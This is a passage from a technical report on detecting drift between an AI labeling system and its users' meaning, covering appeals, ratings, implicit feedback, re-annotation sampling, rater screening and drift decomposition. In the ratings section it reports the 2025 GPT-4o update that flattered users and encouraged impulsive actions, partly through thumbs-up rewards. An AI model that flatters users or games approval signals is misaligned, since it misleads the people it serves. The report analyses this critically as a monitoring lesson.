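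Appeals also reveal more about wrongful removals than about harmful posts that a platform left up. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that in the first half of 2025, users of Tumblr, a blogging platform, filed 7,656 appeals about their own posts or accounts, and Tumblr approved 3,255 of them. People can also appeal when Tumblr rejects their report about somebody else's post. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 such appeals for the second half of the year. Tumblr approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they did not contest an earlier decision. This is weak evidence that Tumblr rarely misses harmful posts, because a missed post is counted only if someone notices it, reports it, has the report rejected and then appeals.

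Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of the refusals, Courthouse News reported. Such complaints seem to succeed much less often inside the platforms. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a HateAid investigation in which 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025.

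Internal and external appeals involve different cases, and people who go to an outside body may have stronger ones. Still, a platform's internal reversal rate can be low even when there is a large gap between its definition of a term and its users' definition. The platform's own reviewers apply its reading, so their reversals measure how often the first decision departed from that reading. If the platform and its users define hate speech differently, a reviewer who follows the policy will uphold the decisions that users object to.

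Some reversals don't reflect how anyone interpreted a category term. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of default decisions, in which the center rules for the user on procedural grounds because the platform has not supplied the content. Case volume is also hard to interpret. The center received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, and growing awareness of a new service is a more likely explanation than a ninefold rise in errors.

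### Ratings and expectations

Ratings are easier to collect than complaints, but they depend heavily on what users expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six language models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. A web page first introduced the model, but for two thirds of participants it described a better or worse model than the one they would use. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

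Before the tasks, people who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read a deflated one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of people's work depended on which model they used, not on the description they had read.

Morabito and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with changes in people's impressions. The table gives standardized coefficients, so 0.47 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the factor in the first column was associated with an increase of 0.47 standard deviations in the impression.

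| | Change in perceived usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality differed significantly from zero. Noise in the quality scores may explain part of this. GPT-5 assigned the scores, and they correlated with human scores at only 0.30, about as closely as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. But the scores were precise enough to distinguish the better models from the worse ones. The study covered a single session and its questions were about the model as a whole, so it doesn't show how people would rate individual labels.

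The results give the help desk a reason not to compare average ratings between customer groups. If the sales team promised payroll offices a system that "knows what's urgent" and told technology firms that it makes mistakes, the payroll offices could rate it lower even if the gap were the same for both groups.

### When good ratings hide a problem

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and launched. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw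 the update three days later.

In training the update, OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later judged had probably amplified the shift toward agreeable answers. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because that assessment was early and the update included other changes. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

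The users in the trial accurately reported what they liked. But people can enjoy a flattering answer without wanting an assistant that flatters them, and a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. A clerk may likewise give a thumbs-up when a trivial ticket gets an answer within minutes. If the company trained its system on such ratings, the system would learn to mark more tickets as urgent and the ratings would improve, so they would no longer be an independent check.

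User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the mistake. OpenAI monitored this feedback and other signals over the two days after the rollout, and by the end of that time the problem was clear. Averages from the trial had not shown the problem, partly because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch and the trial did not measure it in enough detail.

### Feedback inside conversations

Users of a chat assistant often express dissatisfaction in their next message without pressing a feedback button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted such messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. In the 109 conversations they labeled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback.

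Automatic methods miss much of this feedback. With the best prompt that Liu and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. An operator who counts feedback this way therefore multiplies the earlier formula by a detection rate d, giving c = G × r × d. If the detector catches 40% of the technology firms' objections but only 20% of the clerks', perhaps because clerks write more tersely, the comparison is off by another factor of two.

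Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read those requests, they found users praising the model for complying when it should have refused.

Implicit dissatisfaction is harder to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer, and the study tested how well models could identify them. It scored the models by AUPRC, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are flagged correctly, averaged over all possible cutoffs, so random guessing would score 17.8%.

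| Method | Assistant's answer only | User's next message only | User's previous and next messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained on the data | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted without examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| Anomaly detection (local outlier factor) | 26.2% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

Even the best method was wrong about most of the messages it flagged. BERT-small did almost as well when given the assistant's answer as when given the user's reaction to it. Anomaly detection, which looks for unusual messages, improved greatly once it could compare two messages from the same user. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER", which is more informative when compared with the longer request before it. Saito and colleagues had little data, and scores varied by several points between random splits, so small differences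 in the table mean little.

User feedback is still worth extracting because it can contain information that a model lacks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to difficult questions, for instance by swapping one programming library for another. A small model asked to improve the answers fixed 43% of the errors on its own and 78% when it also received simulated user feedback. A large model's rate rose from 86% to 96%. In cases where the large model fixed the error only with feedback, an LLM judge comparing its two versions chose the correct one just 55% of the time. An operator who relied on such a judge to decide whether user feedback is useful would often reach the wrong conclusion.

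Don-Yehiya and colleagues also sorted feedback from real conversations. A model judged that only 47.9% of it should apply to every user who asks the same question. It classed the rest as personal, as when somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's verdicts. Filtering out personal feedback makes sense for training a general assistant, but it could discard feedback that a drift monitor needs. For example, "Anything before payday is urgent" would look like one clerk's preference, although most payroll offices share it. The help desk should therefore group feedback by type of customer before it decides what is personal.

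### Do users who adapt hide the gap?

Users who get poor results may change how they write instead of complaining. Suppose payroll clerks discover that the system marks tickets containing the word "down" as urgent, so they start writing "payroll down" when a tax table has a fault. If this gets 100 of their 150 missed tickets marked urgent, the measured gap falls from 30% to 20%, although neither the system nor what the clerks mean by "urgent" has changed. Complaints would probably fall too, but newly hired clerks who don't know the trick would still get poor service.

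It is unclear whether this happens often. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 conversations from the WildChat collection. They separated what each opening message requested from how the user phrased it. Regular users kept making new kinds of request, but their phrasing settled into two to four patterns within about five conversations. The fitted curves imply that by the twentieth conversation, a regular user had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. Users did not converge on a common style. When 246 of them switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again.

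Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found similar habits among about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. As individuals kept using the service, their sentences grew 6–10% longer, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat contains unusually many heavy users.

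These logs show that users form stable habits, but not why they keep them. A user may settle on a phrasing because it works or because the answers seem good enough, and Zhu and colleagues had no data on satisfaction or success to distinguish the two. Their method also would not detect the clerks' trick, since "payroll down" changes the content of the request and they measured only the phrasing around it. The claim that early adaptation hides interpretation gaps is therefore an inference rather than a finding. The evidence does count against the idea that users keep adjusting until the gap disappears.

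The company can look for adaptation directly by comparing the gap on customers' first few tickets with the gap on their later ones, or by asking in its survey whether the sender worded the ticket to get a faster reply. It should also track complaints separately by the date customers joined, because a new group that seldom complains will lower the overall complaint rate.

Losing customers can create the same false improvement. If half of the payroll offices have a gap of 40% and half have a gap of 20%, the average is 30%. Once the first half cancel, the average falls to 20% and complaints fall too. Zhu and colleagues don't establish when or why dissatisfied users leave without complaining, so the company has to ask departing customers.

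### Locating a gap and measuring it

Complaints, corrections and successful appeals are most useful for locating a gap because each points to a particular case. If all three complaints from payroll offices concern tax tables close to payday, the company knows which tickets to examine next, whatever the reporting rate. Rephrased requests can also help locate a gap once a person has read them. A low rating or a canceled contract seldom identifies the label that caused it. None of these signals will reveal errors that benefit the sender, so staff have to search for those errors or invite users to lead an audit.

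To estimate the size of the gap, the company needs answers about randomly chosen decisions, including those nobody contested. It can then use the complaint rate as a rough gauge until the next survey. The help desk might survey 100 payroll tickets each quarter, or sooner if complaints per ticket double or the company changes its complaint form.

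## How does periodic re-annotation work?

Periodic re-annotation uses paid raters instead of a customer survey. The raters label a fresh sample of cases at regular intervals, and the operator compares their labels with the system's. The operator must decide which cases to sample, who labels them, how many people label each one, what instructions they get and how often to repeat the process.

Netflix ran such a loop for the short texts that tell its members why it recommends a show, for instance by comparing a new holiday romance with one they have watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generated hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week and had an LLM judge check each against three criteria. The system revised a failing explanation up to three times and dropped it if it still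 failed. Every week, human raters checked whether the judge was still applying the criteria as they would.

### Which cases to draw

Kong and colleagues drew about 300 explanations a week from three groups: those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the system dropped. The last group matters because members never see dropped explanations and so can't complain that one was wrongly dropped. The sample favored newer titles, where they expected drift to appear first, and they kept its makeup the same each week so that they could compare the results.

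A sample like this must be weighted to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the help desk draws 150 payroll tickets that its system marked urgent and 150 that it did not. The clerks disagree with the system on 75% of the first group and 18.75% of the second, which averages to 47%. But the system marks only a fifth of payroll tickets urgent, so the interpretation gap is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1875 = 30%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 300 random tickets. The sample gives a more precise estimate of how many urgent marks are wrong, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points instead of 11, because 300 random tickets would include only about 60 marked urgent.

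### How many labels does it take to see a fall?

The number of labels depends mostly on the size of the fall. To compare an old sample with a new one of the same size, the standard approximation for the number of cases in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new agreement rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂.

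| Fall in agreement | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 94% to 70% | 37 |
| 94% to 85% | about 180 |
| 94% to 91% | about 1,200 |

For the first row, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.21) / 0.24² ≈ 36.3, which rounds up to 37. For the last row, it is 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0819) / 0.03² ≈ 1,205. If the company has enough old labels to know the 94% almost exactly, only the new sample adds uncertainty, and the last figure drops to about 555.

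The first and last rows can describe the same event. If payroll offices send one ticket in eight, 70% agreement on their tickets pulls overall agreement down to 91%. The company would need about 1,200 tickets from the whole queue to notice this, but only 37 from payroll offices. Sampling each customer group separately is therefore usually the best use of a small budget. This works only for groups the company has thought to separate, so it should still label some tickets drawn at random from the whole queue.

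By the same formula, a weekly random sample of 300 would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 94% to about 87% between one week and the next. To detect slower changes, the operator has to pool several weeks of samples.

### Choosing cases with Threadsafe

A system's own predictions can also guide the choice of cases. Yue and Vance, who found that language models mistake the word "you" for toxicity, designed a method called Threadsafe that does this. Threadsafe uses a tenth of the labeling budget on a pilot sample, then fits a model that predicts the human label of every remaining comment. It collects the other labels in four waves and refits the model before each one. A comment is more likely to be sampled if its label would strongly affect the answer and the model's prediction is uncertain. Part of every wave is drawn uniformly at random, so that errors in the model cannot exclude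 any kind of comment.

The final estimate adds up the predictions for all the cases and then corrects them with the human labels. The help desk could use the same formula to count its errors:

errors = Σ p + Σ (d − p) / π

The first sum runs over all tickets, and p is the predicted chance that a clerk would reject the system's label. The second sum runs over only the tickets that clerks labeled, where d is 1 if the clerk rejected the system's label and 0 otherwise, and π is the ticket's chance of being sampled. Dividing by π lets each of these tickets stand in for similar ones that nobody labeled.

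Suppose the model gives 800 payroll tickets a 10% chance of error and the other 200 a 50% chance, which predicts 80 + 100 = 180 errors. When every ticket counts equally, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), or 0.3 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. With 170 labels, the company would sample 15% of the first group (120 tickets) and 25% of the second (50 tickets). If clerks reject 27 labels in the first group, where the model expected 12, and 30 in the second, where it expected 25, the estimate is:

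180 + (27 − 12) / 0.15 + (30 − 25) / 0.25 = 180 + 100 + 20 = 300 errors

The model missed 120 of the 300 errors, but the labels corrected for this. The correction is right on average however bad the model's predictions are, though a poor model requires more labels for the same precision.

In this example, the method is barely more precise than a random sample of 170 tickets. It helps more when some cases affect the estimate far more than others. For example, Yue and Vance estimate whether toxicity rises deeper in a thread, and the comments at the extremes carry the most weight in that estimate. They ran simulated audits on seven collections of conversations in which every comment already had a human label. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals for such trends were typically about half as wide as those from random samples. Random samples would need roughly four times as many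 labels to match that precision. On the news comments, 1,000 labels were typically enough to rule out the false rise that Claude Haiku reported, but 250 were not.

The simulations also tested a common shortcut, in which an analyst uses a random sample to convert the system's scores into probabilities and then adds these up for all cases. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value in only 21% of audits with 250 labels and 5% with 8,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate.

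### Who should label the cases

No sampling method can correct for choosing the wrong raters. Threadsafe estimates what its raters would say about all the cases, so if the help desk hired technology staff as raters, it would get a precise estimate of the wrong gap.

A moderation filter built at GovTech, a Singapore government agency, shows why local raters matter and why they are hard to use. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes the filter, which is for Singlish, an English creole that mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In Singlish, "ceca" is a slur for Indian nationals, from the initials of a trade agreement, so a rater from elsewhere would probably miss it. However, Foo and Khoo used three language models to label the 138,000 forum comments in the training data, with a prompt that explained local slang.

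They then hired 95 workers who understood Singlish to check the labels on 11,997 comments, with three workers per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe for only 52.9% of comments, so two workers chosen at random disagreed on about 31%. All three agreed about "toxic" for 67.3% of comments and about "self-harm" for 95.5%. When the workers were unanimous and the models were too, the workers and models gave the same answer 94.1% of the time. But this figure covers only 3,332 comments and excludes the disputed ones, where differences in interpretation would be most likely to appear.

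Foo and Khoo conclude that crowdsourcing is of limited use for subjective terms and that well-prompted models label more consistently. This may be a good reason to train a filter on model labels, but not to monitor the filter with them, because the models apply the definitions in their prompt, and disagreement among Singaporeans is part of what a monitor has to measure. The filter scored an AUPRC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for OpenAI's moderation service, but this result is limited in a similar way because the same three models also labeled the test data.

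Later tests relied more on people. *RabakBench*, a collection of about 5,300 local examples presented in *Lost in Localization* (2025), included human validation. On its Singlish portion, the original filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 58.4. OpenAI's service, which had lost to the filter on the filter's own test, scored 64.0. The filter's successor scored 87.1, according to *LionGuard 2* (2025). The new labels may explain why the original filter lost its first place, but so may the different metrics and texts used in the two tests. For *LionGuard 2*, native speakers also helped to assemble 391 difficult cases in several languages. The new filter led on Chinese and Malay but did only moderately well on Tamil, a weakness that a test in Singlish alone would not have shown.

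### How many people per case

At Netflix, at least three raters reviewed each explanation, and the majority's label counted as correct. Having several raters also let the company measure how much they disagreed.

Extra raters make each label more reliable but leave money for fewer cases. In Yue and Vance's simulations, intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one rater per comment as with fixed majority labels, and 1.16 times as wide with three raters. Suppose the help desk can afford 300 judgments, enough for one clerk to label each of 300 tickets or three clerks to label each of 100. Width shrinks with the square root of the number of tickets, so the relative widths are 1.53 with one clerk per ticket and 1.16 × √3 ≈ 2.01 with three. The single labels give an interval about a quarter narrower.

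The company still needs some panels to measure how much the clerks disagree. It might have one clerk label each of 200 random tickets and five clerks label each of another 20, which also comes to 300 judgments. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because a majority's label and one random clerk's label measure slightly different gaps. Yue and Vance also tested panels that start with three raters and add two if the first three disagree. These panels used 3.6 raters per comment on average, and their intervals were only 1.07 times as wide as those with fixed labels.

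### Why old raters and old guidelines reproduce the old reading

Suppose the company keeps its original raters from technology firms and has them label payroll tickets. If they apply "urgent" as they always have, they will agree with the system on about 94% of the tickets, and the company will conclude that nothing is wrong, even though the payroll clerks would agree with the system on only 70%. Using more tickets or larger panels of the same raters would make the 94% estimate more precise but would not reveal the clerks' disagreement.

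Hiring payroll clerks doesn't help if the company then screens them against its old gold labels. If applicants must match at least 17 labels on a test of 20 old-style tickets, a rater who agrees with the old labels 94% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, while a clerk who agrees with them 70% of the time has an 11% chance. The few clerks who pass will be those who happen to read "urgent" as the technology firms do, or who have guessed which answers pass. A fairer screen would use only clear cases on which both groups agree, or check whether applicants label the same ticket the same way twice.

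A written guideline can have the same effect on raters who pass any screen. At Netflix, writing experts drafted the guidelines that the company used to train its raters, and the same guidelines supplied the first version of the judge's instructions. The weekly comparison therefore tests whether the judge and the raters apply one document in the same way. If members began to find a certain comparison misleading but the guideline allowed it, the judge and the raters would both keep passing it. Kong and colleagues consider the shared guideline an advantage because a single revision updates both sides. That helps only after somebody notices that the guideline is out of date, which the agreement scores cannot show.

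The size of the possible mistake is easy to state:

|measured gap − true gap| ≤ share of cases on which the raters and the reference population differ

If payroll clerks label 24% of tickets differently than raters trained on the guideline would, the true gap could be as high as 30% when the measured gap is 6%.

The company can find out how much the guideline matters by randomly splitting its clerks into two groups. One group labels the tickets using the guideline, and the other answers only a plain question, such as "Should this ticket be answered before ordinary ones?" The first group's labels show whether the system follows the policy, and the second group's show whether it does what clerks want. If the system agrees with 92% of the first group's labels and 70% of the second's, the policy needs rewriting before anyone adjusts the system. Clerks without a guideline will probably disagree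 with each other more, so the company should compare the disagreement within each group before deciding that the policy is the problem.

### Netflix's alarm and its blind spot

Each week, Kong and colleagues scored the judge and every rater against the majority label. They used three scores: the share of bad explanations that the judge or rater rejected, the share of good ones that they passed, and the share of bad ones that they rejected for the right reason. An alert would go off if the judge fell below this bar on any of them:

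bar = average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The bar moves because some weeks have harder cases. People's scores vary more on those cases, which lowers the bar, so the judge isn't penalized for errors on cases that people also find hard. Kong and colleagues checked the whole sample and the new titles separately.

During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, no alert went off, but the weekly reviews repeatedly found problems that the scores didn't show. Some verdicts depended on how confidently an explanation was phrased rather than on whether the recommendation was good. Some errors clustered in one genre, such as comparisons of two stand-up specials with the same tags but very different cultural settings. Some explanations met all three criteria but still sounded odd or confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines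 and retune the judge. Raters must write a reason whenever they fail an explanation, which probably makes the patterns easier to find.

The moving bar drops when raters disagree, so the alarm can miss drift. Three raters who score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 average 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the bar is 0.92. Three who score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the bar is 0.50. A judge that scores 0.60 would set off the alarm in the first case but not in the second. The rule treats all disagreement among raters as a sign of hard cases, but raters also disagree when a population splits into groups that read the term differently. The alarm is then least sensitive when it is most needed. An operator can guard against this by adding a fixed minimum score, adding a separate alert for when the raters' scores spread apart, and calculating the bar within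 each group of users.

With few raters, the rule can also be too strict. Three people's scores give only a rough idea of the true spread, and if they are close together by chance, the bar will be high. A judge exactly as good as the three raters would still fall below the bar about 11% of the time, assuming all their scores varied in a bell curve. The raters have another advantage because each one's vote helps to decide the majority. If three raters and a judge are each right 80% of the time, independently, each rater will match the majority on 84% of cases, but the judge will match it on only 74%. Scoring each rater against the others removes this advantage. Given the judge's disadvantages, five weeks without an alert are fair evidence that Netflix's judge applied the guideline about as well as its raters did, but not that members read "high-quality" in the same way.

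### Raters who change their minds while labeling

A change in labels need not mean that the population has changed, even when the right people label the right cases. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners who had built products with language models tested software for creating automatic checks. Their task was to check lists of well-known people and things that GPT-3.5 had extracted from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, wrote or edited criteria, and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes.

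Shankar and colleagues describe what they call criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, so labels can stay stable even when the annotator's judgment has changed.

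These participants were inventing their own criteria, so trained raters with a fixed guideline would probably drift less. The study was also small, and its sessions were short. But payroll clerks who have never had to define "urgent" are in much the same position as the participants, and their labels may differ between the first hour and the fifth.

The company can detect a shift in its clerks' labeling standard by having them label the same cases twice. Suppose clerks label 60 tickets in the morning and see them again, mixed with new ones, in the afternoon. What payroll offices mean by "urgent" won't have changed in a few hours, so any difference comes from slips or from a shift in the clerks' standard. Slips should go in both directions about equally. If ten labels change, five each way, the clerks are just a little inconsistent. If nine change to "urgent" and one changes the other way,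 their standard has probably moved, because slips alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

Shankar and colleagues suggest having people grade outputs again after their criteria change. The help desk could also start each round with about 20 practice tickets, discard those labels, and shuffle the remaining tickets so that any change in how clerks label during the round affects old and new tickets equally. When rounds are months apart, clerks who have never labeled before could also label the repeated tickets. If their labels match the experienced clerks' old ones, labeling has probably changed how the experienced clerks judge tickets. If they match the experienced clerks' new labels, payroll offices in general may have changed, and an anchor set can help confirm this.

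### How often to repeat it, and what to do after an alarm

More frequent checks reduce the number of errors a shift causes, but they cost more. The larger gap at the payroll offices produces 240 extra mislabeled tickets a month. If the shift can begin at any time, a monthly check comes half a month after it on average, when there have been 120 extra errors. A quarterly check comes a month and a half after it on average, when there have been 360. At 37 tickets per check, monthly checks require 444 labels a year and quarterly checks require 148. The company would therefore pay for 296 more labels a year to avoid about 240 errors per shift. Monthly checks make sense if the company expects at least one such shift a year and a wrong label on a live ticket costs more than a rater's label.

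The benefit also depends on whether the company can fix the system once it has found a problem. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated repairs of an LLM judge that rated an online shop's chatbot for bias, toxicity and personalization on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge scored 500 chatbot turns and received the average of three human scores after each one. At six scheduled points, an automatic method used this feedback to try to improve the judge's prompt. In some runs, the mix of high and low scores changed abruptly after turn 214, but the next update wasn't due until turn 265.

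The next table shows how much smaller the judge's average error was than with the original prompt, for three of the twelve combinations of judge and method. In these runs, low scores came first.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten scoring rules | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten instructions and selected examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
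| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |

The negative figure means that the updated prompt did worse than the original. Four rounds of updates had apparently fitted the scoring rules to the old mix of cases. Across all types of shift, every combination lost some of its advantage just after the change. By the end, all were again better than the original prompt, but most did not return to their earlier level.

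Reacting faster reduced the first method's error over the whole run to 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. In the faster version, an update started once the average error over the latest 20 turns reached 0.4 points. This made updates more frequent, and each one uses extra model calls.

Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback was ideal, since a human score arrived immediately for every turn. A help desk that labels one ticket in ten would need 200 tickets to fill a window of 20, and its labels would arrive later and be disputed more often. The experiment also changed only the mix of scores, not what the human raters meant by them, so it doesn't show how well such updates work when a population's interpretation changes. Netflix has no such evidence yet either, because its repair process never had to start during the live test. The design sensibly requires a person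 to approve new instructions before they go live, and the company keeps the old ones in case it needs to switch back.

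## How can a monitor tell whether the system, the users' meaning or the cases changed?

The help desk's response to a growing gap should depend on whether the system f, the users' reading Y or the mix of tickets P(X) has changed. The company can't tell these apart from a new sample with new labels, because all three may have changed since the last sample. It has to change one at a time and hold the other two fixed.

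### Old and new tickets, old and new labels

The company can do this if it saved some tickets and their human labels when it set up the system. It then makes three comparisons:

- The current system labels the old tickets again. The tickets and their old labels are the same as before, so any change in agreement comes from the system.
- Current users label the same old tickets. If their labels differ from the old ones by more than ordinary inconsistency, the meaning has changed.
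- The original raters and current users both label a sample of new tickets. Their labels show how much the new mix of cases adds.

Write G(f, Y, P) for the gap between a system f and labels Y on tickets from mix P, with 0 for the time of setup and 1 for now. The total change in the gap is the sum of three parts:

system part = G(f₁, Y₀, P₀) − G(f₀, Y₀, P₀)

meaning part = G(f₁, Y₁, P₀) − G(f₁, Y₀, P₀)

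case part = G(f₁, Y₁, P₁) − G(f₁, Y₁, P₀)

The next table applies this to three invented scenarios. Each figure is the share of tickets on which the current system differs from the label. In every scenario, the system differed from 6% of the old labels at setup.

| Tickets and labels | App launch | Payroll offices join | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tickets, old labels | 6% | 6% | 24% |
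| Old tickets, current users' labels | 6% | 18% | 8% |
| New tickets, original raters' labels | 13% | 6% | 24% |
| New tickets, current users' labels | 13% | 30% | 8% |

In the app launch, a new product raises the share of borderline tickets from one in ten to three in ten. The original raters' labels on the new tickets differ from the system's as often as the current users' labels do, so the system would have struggled with these tickets from the start. The company should still compare the two groups' labels ticket by ticket, because if each group differs from the system on a different 13% of tickets, the groups differ from each other on 26%.

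When the payroll offices join, the system still matches the old labels, so it hasn't changed. Having both groups label the same tickets shows that they interpret the category differently, because the clerks reject many labels that the original raters accept. The case mix also changes, which makes this difference matter more. Small faults close to payday make up 2% of the old tickets and 17% of the new ones, and the clerks reject the system's label on about four fifths of them. A company that relabeled only its old tickets would find 12 points of the 24-point rise.

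In the last scenario, the system and the users' meaning change together. The technology firms begin to care more about deadlines than outages, and in the same quarter the model's vendor releases an update that also gives deadlines more weight. The live gap rises only from 6% to 8%, but disagreement with the old labels rises to 24%. If fresh labels on the old tickets differ from the previous version's labels on 25% of tickets and from the updated version's on 8%, undoing the update would roughly triple the gap. An operator who looked only at the old labels would probably make that mistake.

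This check works even if the previous version is no longer running, as long as the company saved that version's labels. Saving them is a sensible precaution with hosted models. During the study for *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) lost access to one of twelve models because the provider had restricted it as outdated.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The update added 18 points of error when measured against the old labels, which the formula uses for the system part, but removed 17 points when measured against the fresh labels. Both figures are correct, but the company wants to match its current customers, so it should use the second figure to decide whether to keep the update.

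Methods from other fields also split a fall in performance into parts, but they usually assume that one of the three factors stays fixed. *TRACE* (2026) separates the effect of replacing a model from the effect of changed cases, but assumes that the right label for each case stays the same. That assumption fails in the update scenario, so this kind of analysis would count the whole 18 points as damage.

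*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) examines why credit models get worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It first tests whether a change in the makeup of the borrowers explains the decline, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes whatever remains to the model's own deterioration, which it interprets as concept drift. That remainder also includes any error from the earlier steps. Fresh labels on old tickets measure the change in meaning directly, but the company has to pay for them.

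*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests within subgroups whether a drop in model performance comes from changed cases or from changed outcomes for similar cases. The help desk can do the same by filling in the table above separately for each industry.

### How relabeling can create false drift

Exam boards have long had current scorers mark old answers again. NAEP, a US national school testing program, uses answers from previous years to qualify scorers during training and to check that scoring stays consistent from year to year. Exam boards want scorers to keep to the old standard, so they treat a difference between the old and new scores as an error to correct. The help desk may instead be looking for such a difference.

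Picking old cases by their original scores can produce such a difference even when nothing has changed, as *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows. Suppose the original raters labeled the same 1,000 tickets twice and called 200 urgent each time, but only 170 tickets were called urgent both times. A ticket labeled urgent in one round then has an 85% chance of being labeled urgent in the other, while a ticket not labeled urgent has a 3.75% chance.

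If the company now picks 100 tickets with each old label and the same raters apply the same standard, they will call about 89 urgent: 85 of those previously labeled "urgent" and 4 of those previously labeled "ordinary". Since 100 had been labeled urgent before, the raters will appear to have become stricter. This happens because an ordinary ticket mislabeled "urgent" is more likely to be picked, and the next label tends to correct the mistake.

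A monitor can avoid this problem by keeping two labels per ticket from the start and comparing fresh labels with the original second labels. Among tickets whose first label was "urgent", 85% of the original second labels were also "urgent". If only 60% of the fresh labels for those tickets are "urgent", the meaning has probably changed. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 rescored answers, Donoghue and Sgammato found that only this kind of analysis, done separately for each original score, was effective. Picking tickets at random, regardless of their old labels, also avoids the problem.

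### Li's anchor method

An operator can check the system against old labels continuously, because no one has to label anything new. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents such a monitor for companies that use an LLM judge to score a product's outputs. When the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated it without notice.

In this report's terms, the judge is f, because it applies words such as "helpful". The product's outputs are the cases, so a worse product changes P(X). Li's method separates changes in the judge from changes in the product and holds the human labels fixed. Li calls the product "the system", so a verdict of "system" means the product has changed.

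The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside an anchor set. Li's main tests used 200 items with human scores.
2. After every fifth live item, pick an anchor at random and have the current judge score it.
3. Compare the judge's score with the human one. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, Li calculates g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2. The value is 0.5 when they match and lower when the judge is stricter than the human.
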